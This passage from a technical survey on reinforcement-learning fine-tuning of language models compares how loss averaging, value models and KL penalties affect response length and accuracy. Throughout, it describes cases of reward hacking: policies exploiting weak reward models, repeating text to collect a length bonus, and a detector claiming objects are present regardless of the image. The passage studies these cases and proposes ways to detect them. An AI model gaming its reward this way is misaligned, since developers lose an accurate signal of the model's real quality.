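A later experiment supports that reading. In *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026) observe that a value model must both determine what a correct result looks like and predict what the policy will do next, and that both are hard. They make both easier by giving the value model up to 31 other responses to the same problem, along with their scores. The policy is never given this material, so the method does not change how the finished model works.

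The value model's input must not include the score of the response it is evaluating, because the model would copy that score at every position and every advantage would be zero. Manvi and colleagues trained a value model with the score included, and it reached zero training error but was useless for telling tokens apart.

To check the predictions' accuracy, they took nine points in each of 16 responses, sampled eight continuations from the policy at each point, and compared the fraction that succeeded with the prediction.

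| Part of the response | Squared error, ordinary value model | Squared error, with other attempts |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Middle third | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Last third | 0.05 | 0.02 |

In the middle of responses, the ordinary value model did worse than a constant forecast of 0.5, which would have a squared error of at most 0.25. PPO implementations have been computing advantages from forecasts like the value model's.

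They then trained Qwen3-1.7B on 1,024 responses, using a fixed value model trained on a much larger set of earlier responses. The table gives accuracy on the 2025 AIME, where the untrained model scored 9.5 percent and GRPO scored 19.0 percent.

| Value model | λ = 0.99 | λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.3 | 11.5 |
| With other attempts | 16.6 | 29.3 |

At λ = 0, the advantages depend entirely on the value model's forecasts. The ordinary value model is too inaccurate for this setting, but with the better one it gives the best results in the comparison. At λ = 0.99, the better forecasts bring no gain because the final score mostly determines the advantage. Both value models learned from the same earlier responses, so extra data cannot explain the difference between them. Extra data may explain part of the lead over GRPO, which had no value model to retain information from those responses.

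Manvi and colleagues measured only accuracy, not gaming, on one small model with right-or-wrong rewards in mathematics. Their preferred setting, λ = 0, is worth testing for gaming because a token that wrongly raises the forecast keeps its full credit, and the later token that brings the forecast back down gets the full penalty. A policy could learn to write text that the value model overrates. This experiment gave the policy little opportunity to do so, because the forecasts came from a single pass over stored responses and the policy never got feedback on new text. Repeated rounds of sampling against a fixed value model would be a much harder test.

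### Does one score for every token invite gaming?

Of these papers, only *S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) claims that the granularity of the reward affects reward hacking. It argues that a single score pushes all tokens of a response in the same direction, and that a few patterns that strongly influence the reward model can then dominate the updates, raising the risk of over-optimization and reward hacking.

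Their alternative splits the score in two stages. It first deletes single words from each sentence, measures how much the reward model's score changes, and uses the changes to divide the score among the sentences. A small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens.

The claim about gaming rests on a weak argument in an appendix. The argument assumes that, for most of the response, the value model's predictions are much smaller than the reward, which amounts to assuming that the value model has failed. Even then, pushing the tokens of one response in the same direction does not give the policy more incentive to produce flawed responses, and the pushes on tokens that good and bad responses share largely cancel, as in GRPO.

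In practice, the method also keeps the feature it is meant to address, a single advantage for the whole response. It multiplies this advantage by a non-negative weight for each token, so every token in a response still moves in the same direction, only by different amounts. Because the weights depend on the tokens, the update generally no longer follows the gradient of the average reward. The method may be replacing one problem with a mild optimization bias.

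Chen and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B on conversations with a 2-billion-parameter reward model. The new method earned a higher training reward than standard PPO, and two other judges also preferred its responses more often. GPT-4o-mini preferred the new method's responses in about 53 percent of comparisons and standard PPO's in 36.5 percent. For a larger reward model from the same family as the training one, the figures were 51.1 and 39.5 percent.

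These results don't show that standard PPO over-optimized its reward. An over-optimized policy would have a high reward, a large divergence from the reference policy and poor judged quality. Standard PPO ended with the lowest reward of the variants and, late in training, had the smallest average divergence, at 0.0052 compared with 0.0084 for the new method. It seems to have learned less than the other variants. No run recorded how the judges' ratings changed as the reward rose.

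The evidence on stability is somewhat better. At a high learning rate, policies trained with two earlier methods that split the score directly among tokens drifted steadily from the reference policy while their reward fell below zero. Drift without any gain in reward is instability, and it suggests that a finer split can amplify errors in the reward model, but this result comes from one illustrative training run per method. In the main runs, the new method's objective fluctuated less from step to step, but the reported spread was larger than the differences between methods. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that dividing a score cannot correct it, so a reward model that overrates bad responses will mislead their method too.

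The clearest reward gaming in these experiments occurred in summarization. Two of the runs with 1-billion-parameter models reached divergences of about 50 and 85 from the reference policy. At β = 0.05, the divergence penalty subtracted about 2.5 and 4.3 points from their reward, but their totals were still higher than those of the other runs. Yet the policy had begun to run words together without spaces, and a GPT judge preferred these runs' summaries to the human-written ones less than 20 percent of the time.

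The reward models are the most likely cause of the reward hacking. Huang and colleagues found that their 1-billion-parameter reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40 percent of comparisons, which is worse than chance. The 6.9-billion-parameter reward models agreed on 77 percent, and the judge preferred the best policy of that size to the human writers nearly 80 percent of the time. The policies grew along with the reward models, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. But every run received its score at the end token, so the placement of the score cannot explain why only some runs showed reward hacking.

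## Controlled comparisons of how per-token losses are averaged

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage instead of estimating a value for each token, but it still computes its loss token by token. The training software then combines the token losses into one number. Because responses differ in length, how it combines them determines how much a long response counts. This choice can change how long a model's responses become, even when the reward does not depend on length.

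### Two ways to average

Take a group of G responses in which response i has T_i tokens. Let L_{i,t} be PPO's clipped quantity at token t, calculated with the advantage A_i of the whole response. GRPO averages within each response first and then across responses:

J_response = (1/G) Σ_i (1/T_i) Σ_t L_{i,t}.

The main alternative averages over all tokens in the group at once:

J_token = (1/N) Σ_i Σ_t L_{i,t}, where N = T_1 + … + T_G.

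Suppose two wrong responses have 100 and 1,000 tokens, each with an advantage of −1. Response averaging penalizes each token of the long response a tenth as much as each token of the short one. Token averaging penalizes every token equally, which gives the long response ten times the total weight. Its contribution to the update is typically only about 3.2 times as large (the square root of ten), because the gradients of successive tokens point in largely unrelated directions.

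The correct weighting follows from the gradient of the average reward. Each response contributes its advantage times the sum of its token gradients, A_i (g_1 + … + g_{T_i}), with no division by length. Dividing every contribution by the same constant only rescales the update, but dividing each by the response's own length amounts to replacing A_i with A_i/T_i. If wrong responses have an advantage of −1 and correct ones +1, the magnitude shrinks to 0.01 at 100 tokens and 0.001 at 1,000, so the update pushes wrong responses to become longer and correct ones to become shorter.

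These pushes partly cancel because the advantages in a group add up to zero. If the text so far gave no sign of whether a response was going well, and correct and wrong responses had the same lengths, there would be no net push on length. The drift arises when the text so far does indicate the likely result, because the policy then learns to keep writing when a solution has gone wrong and to stop sooner when it has gone right.

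Token averaging removes most, but not all, of this bias because N includes the response's own length. In a group of 16 equally long responses, doubling the length of one wrong response reduces the penalty on each of its tokens by about 6 percent, compared with 50 percent under response averaging.

### Dr. GRPO and longer wrong responses

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model trained with GRPO, wrote steadily longer responses during training, and many researchers took this as a sign that it was learning to reason. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argued that some of the growth might come from dividing by the response length, T_i. They found the same error, which predates GRPO, in several popular open-source PPO implementations, although PPO's formula sums over tokens. They suspect it came from pretraining code, where dividing by length is harmless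 because every text fills a context of fixed length.

Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right") removes GRPO's division by response length and its division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Wrong responses grew progressively longer under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO, which maintained reasoning performance. Because Dr. GRPO makes both changes at once, this comparison does not isolate the effect of the averaging rule, although only the division by length has an obvious connection to response length.

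The paper's headline accuracy is weaker evidence about averaging, because the recipe also included a particular prompt template and set of problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 16.7 percent of the 2024 AIME problems before training and 43.3 percent after 27 hours of Dr. GRPO on eight GPUs, a large gain for little compute.

Liu, Chen and colleagues also give reasons not to treat longer responses as evidence of better reasoning. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, wrote passages of self-correction before any reinforcement learning. Self-reflection became more frequent in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, but responses that contained it were not necessarily more accurate.

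*R²PO* (2026) reports average response lengths on 100 grade-school math problems before training and after 100 steps of GRPO. Correct responses went from 211.6 to 212.0 tokens, and wrong ones from 281.2 to 295.3. The direction fits the theory, but wrong responses grew by only 5 percent. As a model improves, it fails on a different, probably harder, set of problems, so the average wrong response can get longer even if no individual response does.

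*RL in Name Only?* (2025) varied the training data, using a simpler fine-tuning method with the same length bias. A model trained on both correct and wrong responses wrote longer text than one trained only on correct responses. This result is also consistent with the length-bias explanation, although adding wrong responses changes more than the length weighting.

Length bias doesn't explain every difference between training only on correct responses and training only on wrong ones. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared the accuracy of models trained each way. Repeating the comparison with Dr. GRPO's correction for length bias produced the same trends.

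The cleanest test of dividing by response length is in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from the Qwen team at Alibaba. The team trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 4,096 math problems, with responses of up to 32,768 tokens. Their basic method summed the per-token losses in each response, and one variant differed only in dividing that sum by the response's length. The variant trained stably but scored lower on 90 competition problems. This is good evidence that the division hurts accuracy, but the comparison did not track response length.

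### DAPO and averaging over tokens

*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, adopted token averaging because response averaging gives each token in a long response little weight. The model therefore learns less from the reasoning in good long responses and is barely penalized for the gibberish and repetition that the team often saw in very long bad ones. In their runs, response averaging led to what they considered an unhealthy rise in response length and randomness, and token averaging restrained it.

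Researchers started from GRPO with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, added one technique at a time, and measured accuracy on the 2024 AIME. Changing how per-token losses were averaged produced a small gain in accuracy.

| Technique added | AIME 2024 accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 30 |
| Ignoring truncated responses | 36 |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 38 |
| Gradual penalty for very long responses | 41 |
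| Token averaging | 42 |
| Replacing prompts whose responses were all correct or all wrong | 50 |

Token averaging added one point, which could easily be noise on a test of 30 problems, even with 32 attempts at each. The order also matters, because other techniques had already dealt with overlong responses by the time the team added token averaging. Removing token weighting lowered *VAPO*'s score by seven points, so the contribution of token weighting seems to depend on the rest of the recipe. *DAPO* mainly claims better stability and healthier growth in response length.

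DAPO and Dr. GRPO both give every token in a group the same weight, but DAPO divides the summed loss by the group's total length, while Dr. GRPO divides it by a fixed constant. If one response in a group of four grows from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens and the other three total 500 tokens, the weight of every token in the group falls by a factor of seven under DAPO and stays the same under Dr. GRPO.

### Balanced Aggregation

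Token averaging has a side effect when wrong responses are longer than correct ones, as they usually are in mathematics. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, call it sign-length coupling. Suppose k of the G responses are correct. GRPO's formula then gives each correct response an advantage of √((G−k)/k) and each wrong one −√(k/(G−k)). Write L_{i,t} = A_i d_{i,t}, where d_{i,t} is the part of the loss that remains after taking out the advantage. Substituting the advantages into the token average gives

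J_token = (√(k(G−k))/N) (T₊ d₊ − T₋ d₋),

where T₊ and T₋ are the average lengths of correct and wrong responses, and d₊ and d₋ are the averages of d over their tokens. The lengths multiply the two sides, so if wrong responses are three times as long, they get three times the weight. The same substitution into the response average gives

J_response = (√(k(G−k))/G) (d₊ − d₋),

where d₊ and d₋ now give equal weight to every response. The lengths no longer affect the balance between the two sides, but each long response again has small weights on its tokens.

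Balanced Aggregation is a compromise. It averages over all tokens of the correct responses, does the same for the wrong ones, and combines the two averages in proportion to the number of responses:

J_balanced = (k/G) × (token average over correct responses) + ((G−k)/G) × (token average over wrong responses).

The table adds two correct responses of 200 tokens each to the earlier pair of wrong ones. Half the group is then correct, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Except in the last row, each entry is the total weight with the advantage's sign.

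| | Response averaging | Token averaging | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each correct response, 200 tokens | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Wrong response, 100 tokens | −0.25 | −0.07 | −0.05 |
| Wrong response, 1,000 tokens | −0.25 | −0.67 | −0.45 |
| Both correct responses | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Both wrong responses | −0.50 | −0.73 | −0.50 |
| Net push on an opening token that all four share | −0.00025 | 0 | +0.0016 |

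Whether sign-length coupling is a bias depends on the standard used. The exact gradient of the average reward also sums over tokens, so it has the same coupling that Balanced Aggregation removes.

The last row shows one drawback of removing it. The pushes on an opening token that all four responses share should cancel, and under token averaging they do, whatever the response lengths. Balanced Aggregation instead reinforces the shared opening whenever wrong responses are longer. It also keeps the full length bias when a group contains only one wrong response, since averaging over the tokens of one response is the same as response averaging.

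A slightly biased update might still do better than the exact gradient, because a few very long wrong responses can dominate a small group and make training erratic. Huang, Zeng and colleagues tested this with two models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-1.7B, and two sets of math problems, DAPO-17k (about 17,000 problems) and Polaris (about 53,000). Each run lasted 500 steps, with 128 prompts per step and 16 responses per prompt, and only the aggregation rule differed. They sampled eight responses to each problem in five math benchmarks and one programming benchmark. The table gives average accuracy in percent, first at the best checkpoint and then at the last one.

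| Model and training set | Response averaging | Token averaging | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 35.8 / 34.5 | 36.0 / 33.6 | 36.3 / 34.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.5 / 44.8 | 48.8 / 43.6 | 49.3 / 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1 / 31.7 | 35.4 / 32.9 | 34.2 / 33.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1 / 46.1 | 48.4 / 43.5 | 48.8 / 46.4 |

At the best checkpoint, the three rules are nearly tied, with averages of 41.9, 42.1 and 42.2. At the last checkpoint, Balanced Aggregation averages 40.2, response averaging 39.3 and token averaging 38.4. Balanced Aggregation therefore helps mostly by reducing the drop in accuracy late in training.

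The paper also reports how often at least one of the eight responses was correct, which makes 16 comparisons in total. Balanced Aggregation had the best score in ten, and each of the other rules in three. Token averaging had the best score in three of the four comparisons for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on Polaris. For Qwen3-1.7B on the same data, Balanced Aggregation had the lowest final score for at least one correct response in eight (55.5, compared with 57.3 for response averaging). Many of the differences are below one point, and the paper reports no repeated runs, so the ranking is tentative at best.

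Huang, Zeng and colleagues also conclude that token averaging suits Qwen2.5-Math-7B and response averaging suits Qwen3-1.7B. They argue that response averaging does more harm when response lengths vary more, as they did for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and that token averaging does more harm when correct and wrong responses differ more in length, as they did for Qwen3-1.7B. The explanation is plausible, but the pattern is weak. Token averaging beat response averaging in six of eight comparisons on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and each method won four of eight on Qwen3-1.7B.

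As further evidence of bias, the paper shows that the loss stayed well above zero under token averaging and close to zero under the other rules. This difference follows from the arithmetic of averaging and doesn't show that training went badly. Before an update, every probability ratio is 1, so the token-averaged loss in the example above is (1,100 − 400)/1,500 = 0.47. Adding a constant to the loss would change its value without changing the gradient.

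Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization*, noticed the same imbalance and changed the advantages instead of the averaging. They calculate the mean and standard deviation of the reward over all tokens in the group, so a long response counts for more in the baseline. In the example, the correct responses' advantage becomes 1.66 and the wrong ones' −0.60, which makes their total weights equal again. Adding this to DAPO raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average on six math benchmarks from 47.0 to 48.6. Like Balanced Aggregation, the change gives a net push to openings that all responses share.

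### A task where longer responses find more objects

Chaybouti, Dahou and colleagues (2026), in *Falcon Perception-HD*, trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model that writes out the location of every matching object in an image, one after another. The reward subtracts 1 for each missed object and 0.3 for each false detection. A longer response in object detection usually lists more objects, whereas in mathematics the extra length may be only padding. The researchers argue that response averaging discourages the model from listing more objects, so they use Dr. GRPO's fixed divisor instead.

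Dividing by length can reverse which response is reinforced more. Suppose one response finds nearly everything in 1,000 tokens and has an advantage of 1, while another finds fewer objects in 300 tokens and has an advantage of 0.5. The incomplete response then gets a weight of 0.0017 per token and the complete one only 0.001, so the update reinforces the incomplete response more despite its lower advantage. When advantages are negative, the division favors longer lists instead, so the overall effect isn't obvious in advance.

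The experiment gave mixed results. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of objects found with the share of detections that are correct.

| Objects in the image | Before training | Response averaging | Fixed divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–100 | 78.7 | 80.6 | 80.2 |
| 100–200 | 76.5 | 81.4 | 80.4 |
| 200–300 | 67.4 | 78.7 | 74.5 |
| More than 300 | 55.9 | 61.2 | 69.8 |

The fixed divisor leads by 8.6 points on the most crowded images, as the theory predicts, but response averaging leads by 4.2 points on images with 200 to 300 objects, where the bias should also matter. The 8.6-point lead is weak evidence because two models that used the fixed divisor differ by nearly as much. The paper's main model scored 77.3 on the most crowded images, 7.5 points more than the fixed-divisor run in this comparison.

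The comparison also did not include a count of the objects each model listed, so it is not direct evidence that response averaging led to shorter lists. The size of the length differences is unclear too. Chaybouti and colleagues mention responses of more than 30,000 tokens, but their training settings cap new text at 1,856 tokens.

### Matching the probability ratio to the reward

GSPO, which the Qwen team introduced in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025), replaces GRPO's token-by-token probability ratios with a single ratio for the whole response:

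s_i = (π(y_i | x)/π_old(y_i | x))^(1/T_i).

GSPO's ratio is the geometric mean of the token ratios. Clipping then keeps or discards the entire response. Without the root, changes in a few tokens could shift the ratio sharply, and responses of different lengths would need different clipping ranges. In the earlier example of 200 tokens that each become 2 percent more likely, GSPO's ratio is 1.02 instead of 52. The method matches the granularity of the reward, and Lambert also gives a practical motive for it, which is that token ratios are often numerically unstable.

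GSPO may work because it discards responses that have drifted too far, rather than because of the ratio in its update. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) removed the ratio from the update but still used it to decide which responses to clip. For a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics, the reward curves with and without the ratio in the update mostly overlapped. The paper calls this result preliminary.

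Later in 2025, the Qwen team explained why token-level losses work at all with whole-response rewards. Zheng and colleagues write each token's ratio as 1 + δ_t. The exact correction for a whole response is the product of these ratios, and when every δ_t is small,

(1 + δ_1)(1 + δ_2)…(1 + δ_T) ≈ 1 + δ_1 + δ_2 + … + δ_T.

The right-hand side differs from the sum of the token ratios only by a constant, so both have the same gradient. A token-level loss is therefore a first-order approximation to the whole-response objective. If the policy hasn't changed since it generated the response, the two updates are identical.

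The token-level approximation fails when small changes accumulate. If 100 tokens each become 0.1 percent more likely, the exact update weights the response by 1.11, which is still fairly close to the 1.001 that the token-level update applies to each token. With 1,000 such tokens, the exact weight is 2.72, while the token-level weight is still 1.001. For the approximation to hold on longer responses, the policy must therefore stay closer to the one that generated them.

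Zheng and colleagues name two sources of such changes. One is staleness, which builds up when the software makes several updates from one batch of responses. The other is numerical, because the program that generates text and the one that trains the policy can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Both problems are worse in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks, because a small change can send the token through different ones.

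Their experiments, which took hundreds of thousands of GPU hours, fit the argument, though the failures they observed were training instability rather than reward gaming. They generated text at lower precision than they used for training, to enlarge the numerical gap. With one update per batch, training stayed stable when they corrected for the gap and collapsed quickly when they didn't. With two or four updates per batch, stable training needed both clipping and a technique that reuses the earlier choice of sub-networks.

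### Length bias under GSPO

Matching the ratio to the reward does not remove the length bias. The gradient of GSPO's ratio is

∇s_i = s_i (1/T_i) Σ_t g_t,

so the division by length is still there. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, derive this and multiply each response's loss by its length to cancel the factor. They call the method LUSPO.

They also found that the bias can shorten responses. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that reads images and text, with GRPO and GSPO, changing only the loss. Responses grew longer under GRPO and much shorter under GSPO. Both methods divide by length, so that alone can't explain the difference. At the first update from each batch, the policy hasn't moved yet, so all ratios are 1 and the two methods make the same update. The difference must therefore arise in the later updates, where their ratios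 and clipping differ.

Liu, Yin and colleagues attribute the result to clipping. GSPO discards whole responses, so it removes many more tokens than GRPO does. The clipping range is also narrower for decreases in probability than for increases, which removes more wrong responses than correct ones. Correct responses then dominate the update, and dividing by length favors the short ones. This explanation is consistent with the formulas, but no run changed the clipping range alone.

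LUSPO's responses were much longer than GSPO's, and its accuracy was higher.

| Model | Measure | GSPO | LUSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Average length (tokens) | 2,611 | 3,940 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | AIME 2024 (percent) | 11.8 | 14.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | MATH500 (percent) | 71.0 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | Average length (tokens) | 6,757 | 11,014 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | AIME 2024 (percent) | 76.7 | 83.6 |
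| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | AIME 2025 (percent) | 59.2 | 76.3 |

On the image tasks, LUSPO averaged 45.6, GRPO 44.0 and GSPO 43.6. LUSPO's large gains on text, particularly the 17 points on AIME 2025, suggest that GSPO was shortening useful reasoning. Dr. GRPO's correction stopped wrong responses from getting longer, while LUSPO's made responses longer, so removing the same factor can change length in either direction.

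The training data also affected response length. With GSPO, the image model's responses collapsed in length when it trained on ViRL39K, a set of visual reasoning problems. They grew when the training data also included competition mathematics, which needs longer reasoning. Both runs used the same loss, so its bias only partly determined the change in length.

### Is length drift gaming?

In the basic case, length drift from averaging is an optimization bias rather than reward gaming. A checker gives a wrong response 0 whether it has 100 tokens or 1,000, so the policy gains no reward by writing more. But dividing by length creates an effective objective that favors longer wrong responses. The policy improves on that objective without increasing the average reward, which is the stated objective.

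In real training runs, response length often affects the reward as well. DAPO and LUSPO both lower the reward for responses close to the length limit, and a response cut off before its final answer is usually marked wrong. Longer reasoning can also earn more reward by solving more problems. When responses get longer during training, loss averaging may therefore not be the only cause.

| Cause | Do longer responses earn more reward? | After removing the length division | Independent quality |
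|---|---|---|---|
| Biased update | no | the drift stops | no better |
| Useful reasoning | yes | the growth continues | better |
| Gaming | yes | the growth continues | no better |

The most direct test is to restart training from the same checkpoint with the same reward but a fixed divisor for the loss. If wrong responses stop getting longer, the averaging rule caused the growth. The two runs may learn at different speeds, so it's best to compare lengths at equal reward, separately for correct and wrong responses. A check that needs less compute is to cut the extra text from some long responses, keep the final result, and score them again. If the scores don't change, the extra text didn't directly raise the reward, although it may have helped the policy reach the result.

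To distinguish useful reasoning from gaming of a learned reward model, people could compare the original and shortened responses without seeing the scores. If the reward model scores the long versions higher but people don't prefer them, the policy is probably exploiting the reward model.

A stable length would not rule out gaming either. Response averaging pushes highly rated responses to be shorter, which could offset a reward model's preference for long ones. Correcting the average would then make responses longer, and the developer might wrongly blame the correction.

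The math comparisons had no measure of quality independent of the reward, so they could not have detected gaming of the reward. Chaybouti and colleagues had one, and it revealed a problem unrelated to averaging in a run trained only on images that contained the requested object. Average F1 on a separate benchmark rose from 67.0 to 73.3, but the score for recognizing whether the object was present fell from 59.6 to 38.8. The model had learned to report finding the object regardless of the image. Excluding the tokens that state this decision from the update fixed the problem.

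## Interventions on response length in PPO trained on preferences

A biased way of averaging losses can change response length even when the reward does not depend on length. Scores from reward models trained on human preferences usually vary with length, and responses often grow much longer when PPO trains a policy on these scores. The growth could come from the way PPO turns a whole-response score into token-level updates, or from a reward model that scores long responses too highly. Experiments that change one part of the training at a time help separate these explanations.

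### Comparing responses of similar length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained Llama-7B with PPO on three sets of preferences. In WebGPT, people compared long responses to general questions. In Stack, upvotes decided which response to a technical question was better. In RLCD, a language model wrote the better and worse responses in each conversation by following different instructions. Average response length rose from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

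To find out how much of the reward gain came from length, one study sorted responses into 20-token length bands and compared rewards before and after PPO within each band. If PPO had mainly improved the content, its responses should have scored higher than pre-PPO responses of similar length.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain within length bands | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
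| Share within bands | 2% | 53% | 27% |

On WebGPT, longer responses accounted for all but 2 percent of the reward gain. That figure is shaky, though, because few responses from before and after PPO had similar lengths. In a run with a stronger KL penalty, where the lengths overlapped more, the share not due to length was 15 percent. This share was higher on Stack, probably because responses there were already close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

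A longer response can also be a better one, so a gain from length isn't necessarily gaming. On a WebGPT question about which of four mixtures a magnet would separate, the model chose paper and plastic cups before PPO and correctly chose iron and aluminum nails afterwards, in a much longer response. But PPO also expanded the model's one-sentence answer about why adults don't roll out of bed into a paragraph that digressed into medical conditions.

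### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that measured only length:

R(y) = 1 − |T/L − 1|,

where T is the number of tokens and L is a target length, set to 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The reward peaks at the target and falls on either side, so it does not favor unlimited growth.

Simulated annotators built on OpenAI models compared responses after PPO with responses from the model before PPO. The table gives win rates in percent, where 50 means no improvement.

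| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the reward model | 58 | 58 | 63 |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 56 | 59 | 64 |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53 | 58 | 51 |
| Longest of eight responses, no PPO | 48 | 57 | 52 |

A reward based only on length, with no information about quality, did about as well as a learned one. Annotators may prefer long responses, but this can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight responses sampled before PPO gave longer text than the length-only policy wrote, yet won far less often. The researchers suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the policy had to lengthen its responses with more descriptive text. Consistent with this, the win rate on RLCD fell from 64% to 51% without the penalty.

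### What happens when the penalty changes

These runs also test how the per-token penalty affects length. If it penalizes length itself, raising its coefficient should shorten responses in every setting, and removing it should lengthen them. If it penalizes divergence from the reference policy, as the derivation of the objective implies, its effect on length should depend on how improbable the extra text is under that policy and how much reward the text earns. Singhal and colleagues raised the coefficient from 0.04 to 0.12 with the learned reward, and removed the penalty with the length-only reward.

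| Average length in tokens | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Learned reward, coefficient 0.04 | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Learned reward, coefficient 0.12 | 120 | 250 | 97 |
| Length-only reward, with penalty | 118 | 252 | 98 |
| Length-only reward, no penalty | 167 | 248 | 163 |

The WebGPT results are what we would expect if longer responses were penalized. The Stack results are little evidence for or against this, because the researchers stopped generation at 256 tokens during testing, and an average near 250 means that most responses reached that limit.

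The RLCD results are more informative. Tripling the coefficient lowered the reward from 5.50 to 5.20, so the penalty did restrain the policy, but responses became no shorter. The share of the reward gain within length bands fell from 27 to 19 percent, so the policy lost proportionally more of its other improvements than of its extra length. One would expect this if lengthening a response raised the reward a lot and added little divergence. The overall pattern fits a penalty on divergence better than a penalty on length, although nobody measured the divergence of the added tokens.

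The length-only runs are harder to interpret because of the target length. On RLCD, a 98-token response receives a reward of 0.82 and a 163-token response only 0.64, so the policy without a penalty was not lengthening its responses to increase its reward. The training limit may explain the longer responses. PPO cut RLCD responses off at 156 tokens, so a policy that never produced an end token would have received 0.70, well above the 0.49 for a response of the original average length. On WebGPT, the training limit and the target were both 156 tokens, so a policy that never stopped would have received a perfect score. Under the higher limit used for testing, such a policy produces longer responses than any rewarded in training. Part of the drop from 230 to 120 on WebGPT may likewise reflect whether the policy had learned to stop within the training limit.

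A stronger penalty can help or hurt quality. In the runs with a learned reward, simulated annotators preferred standard PPO to PPO with triple the penalty coefficient in 55 to 57 percent of comparisons on all three datasets. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward but raised the win rate, as judged by DeepSeek-V3. With the weaker penalty, the policy had already reached the stage where more reward came with worse responses, so restraining it helped. Both studies applied the penalty at each token and the score at the end of the response, so granularity doesn't explain the difference.

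### A length bonus for reasoning

Ye, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I*, took the length tax seriously enough to pay it back. They argued that the KL divergence at each token is never negative, so longer responses earn less reward, which could keep a model from learning to reason at length. Their PPO reward was

0.8 × (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − 0.2 × 1,000/T,

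with an initial KL coefficient of 0.05. The second term is a bonus for length in the sense that it becomes less negative as T grows.

With the length bonus, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote longer responses to mathematics problems and began checking its work and trying other approaches. Without the bonus, its responses did not grow. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote longer mathematics responses even without a bonus, but its programming responses grew only with one. Ye and colleagues kept the penalty in every run, so it did not by itself prevent growth. Their results show that rewarding length makes responses longer, but not that the penalty had been suppressing length.

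The bonus is also a poor match for the cost it was meant to offset. Suppose each added token has a log-ratio of 0.02, which costs 0.001 at this coefficient. One more token earns about 0.005 in a response of 200 tokens and 0.00005 in one of 2,000. The bonus would pay five times the cost in the short response and a twentieth of it in the long one. Lengthening a wrong response from 200 to 1,000 tokens would earn 0.8, as much as getting the result right. (These figures leave out the reward normalization in their code, which rescales the bonus relative to the penalty.)

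In many cases, the models learned to collect the bonus by repeating themselves. This is specification gaming, and the KL penalty is badly suited to stopping it because repeated text soon becomes predictable to the reference policy too. Ye and colleagues also tried a different bonus, based on GPT-4o's ratings of each response's effort and creativity. They report no accuracy results for the correctness reward alone, so it is unclear whether either bonus improves accuracy. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct improved from 13.3 to 23.3 percent on the 2024 AIME, which is three more problems out of 30.

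### Changing the reward model

Singhal and colleagues concluded that the reward model is the main source of length growth. Changes to PPO shortened responses compared with standard PPO in many cases, but never to their original length. In one WebGPT run, PPO discarded every response more than 24 tokens above the original average of 100 and replaced it with another from the batch, but the average still rose to 127.

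The reward models had a strong tendency to score longer responses higher. Among eight responses to the same prompt, the correlation between reward and length was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. The preference data had a much weaker length bias, with the longer response preferred only 56 to 63 percent of the time. During training, the reward models' confidence stayed low on most pairs and rose mainly on pairs where length was a clear cue, including many where that cue led to the wrong prediction.

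The best evidence for their conclusion comes from runs that kept PPO the same and changed the reward model's training data. On Stack, they removed preference pairs until longer responses won no more often than shorter ones. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.55 to −0.09. PPO then produced responses of 148 tokens, shorter than before training, and the annotators preferred them to standard PPO's 57 percent of the time. PPO also did not lengthen responses when it used a separate reward model for harmlessness, whose correlation was about −0.3.

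Balancing the data did not work on every dataset. On RLCD the correlation fell only to 0.62, and PPO still lengthened responses, from 59 to 82 tokens. On WebGPT the reward model's accuracy dropped to 52.6 percent, barely better than guessing.

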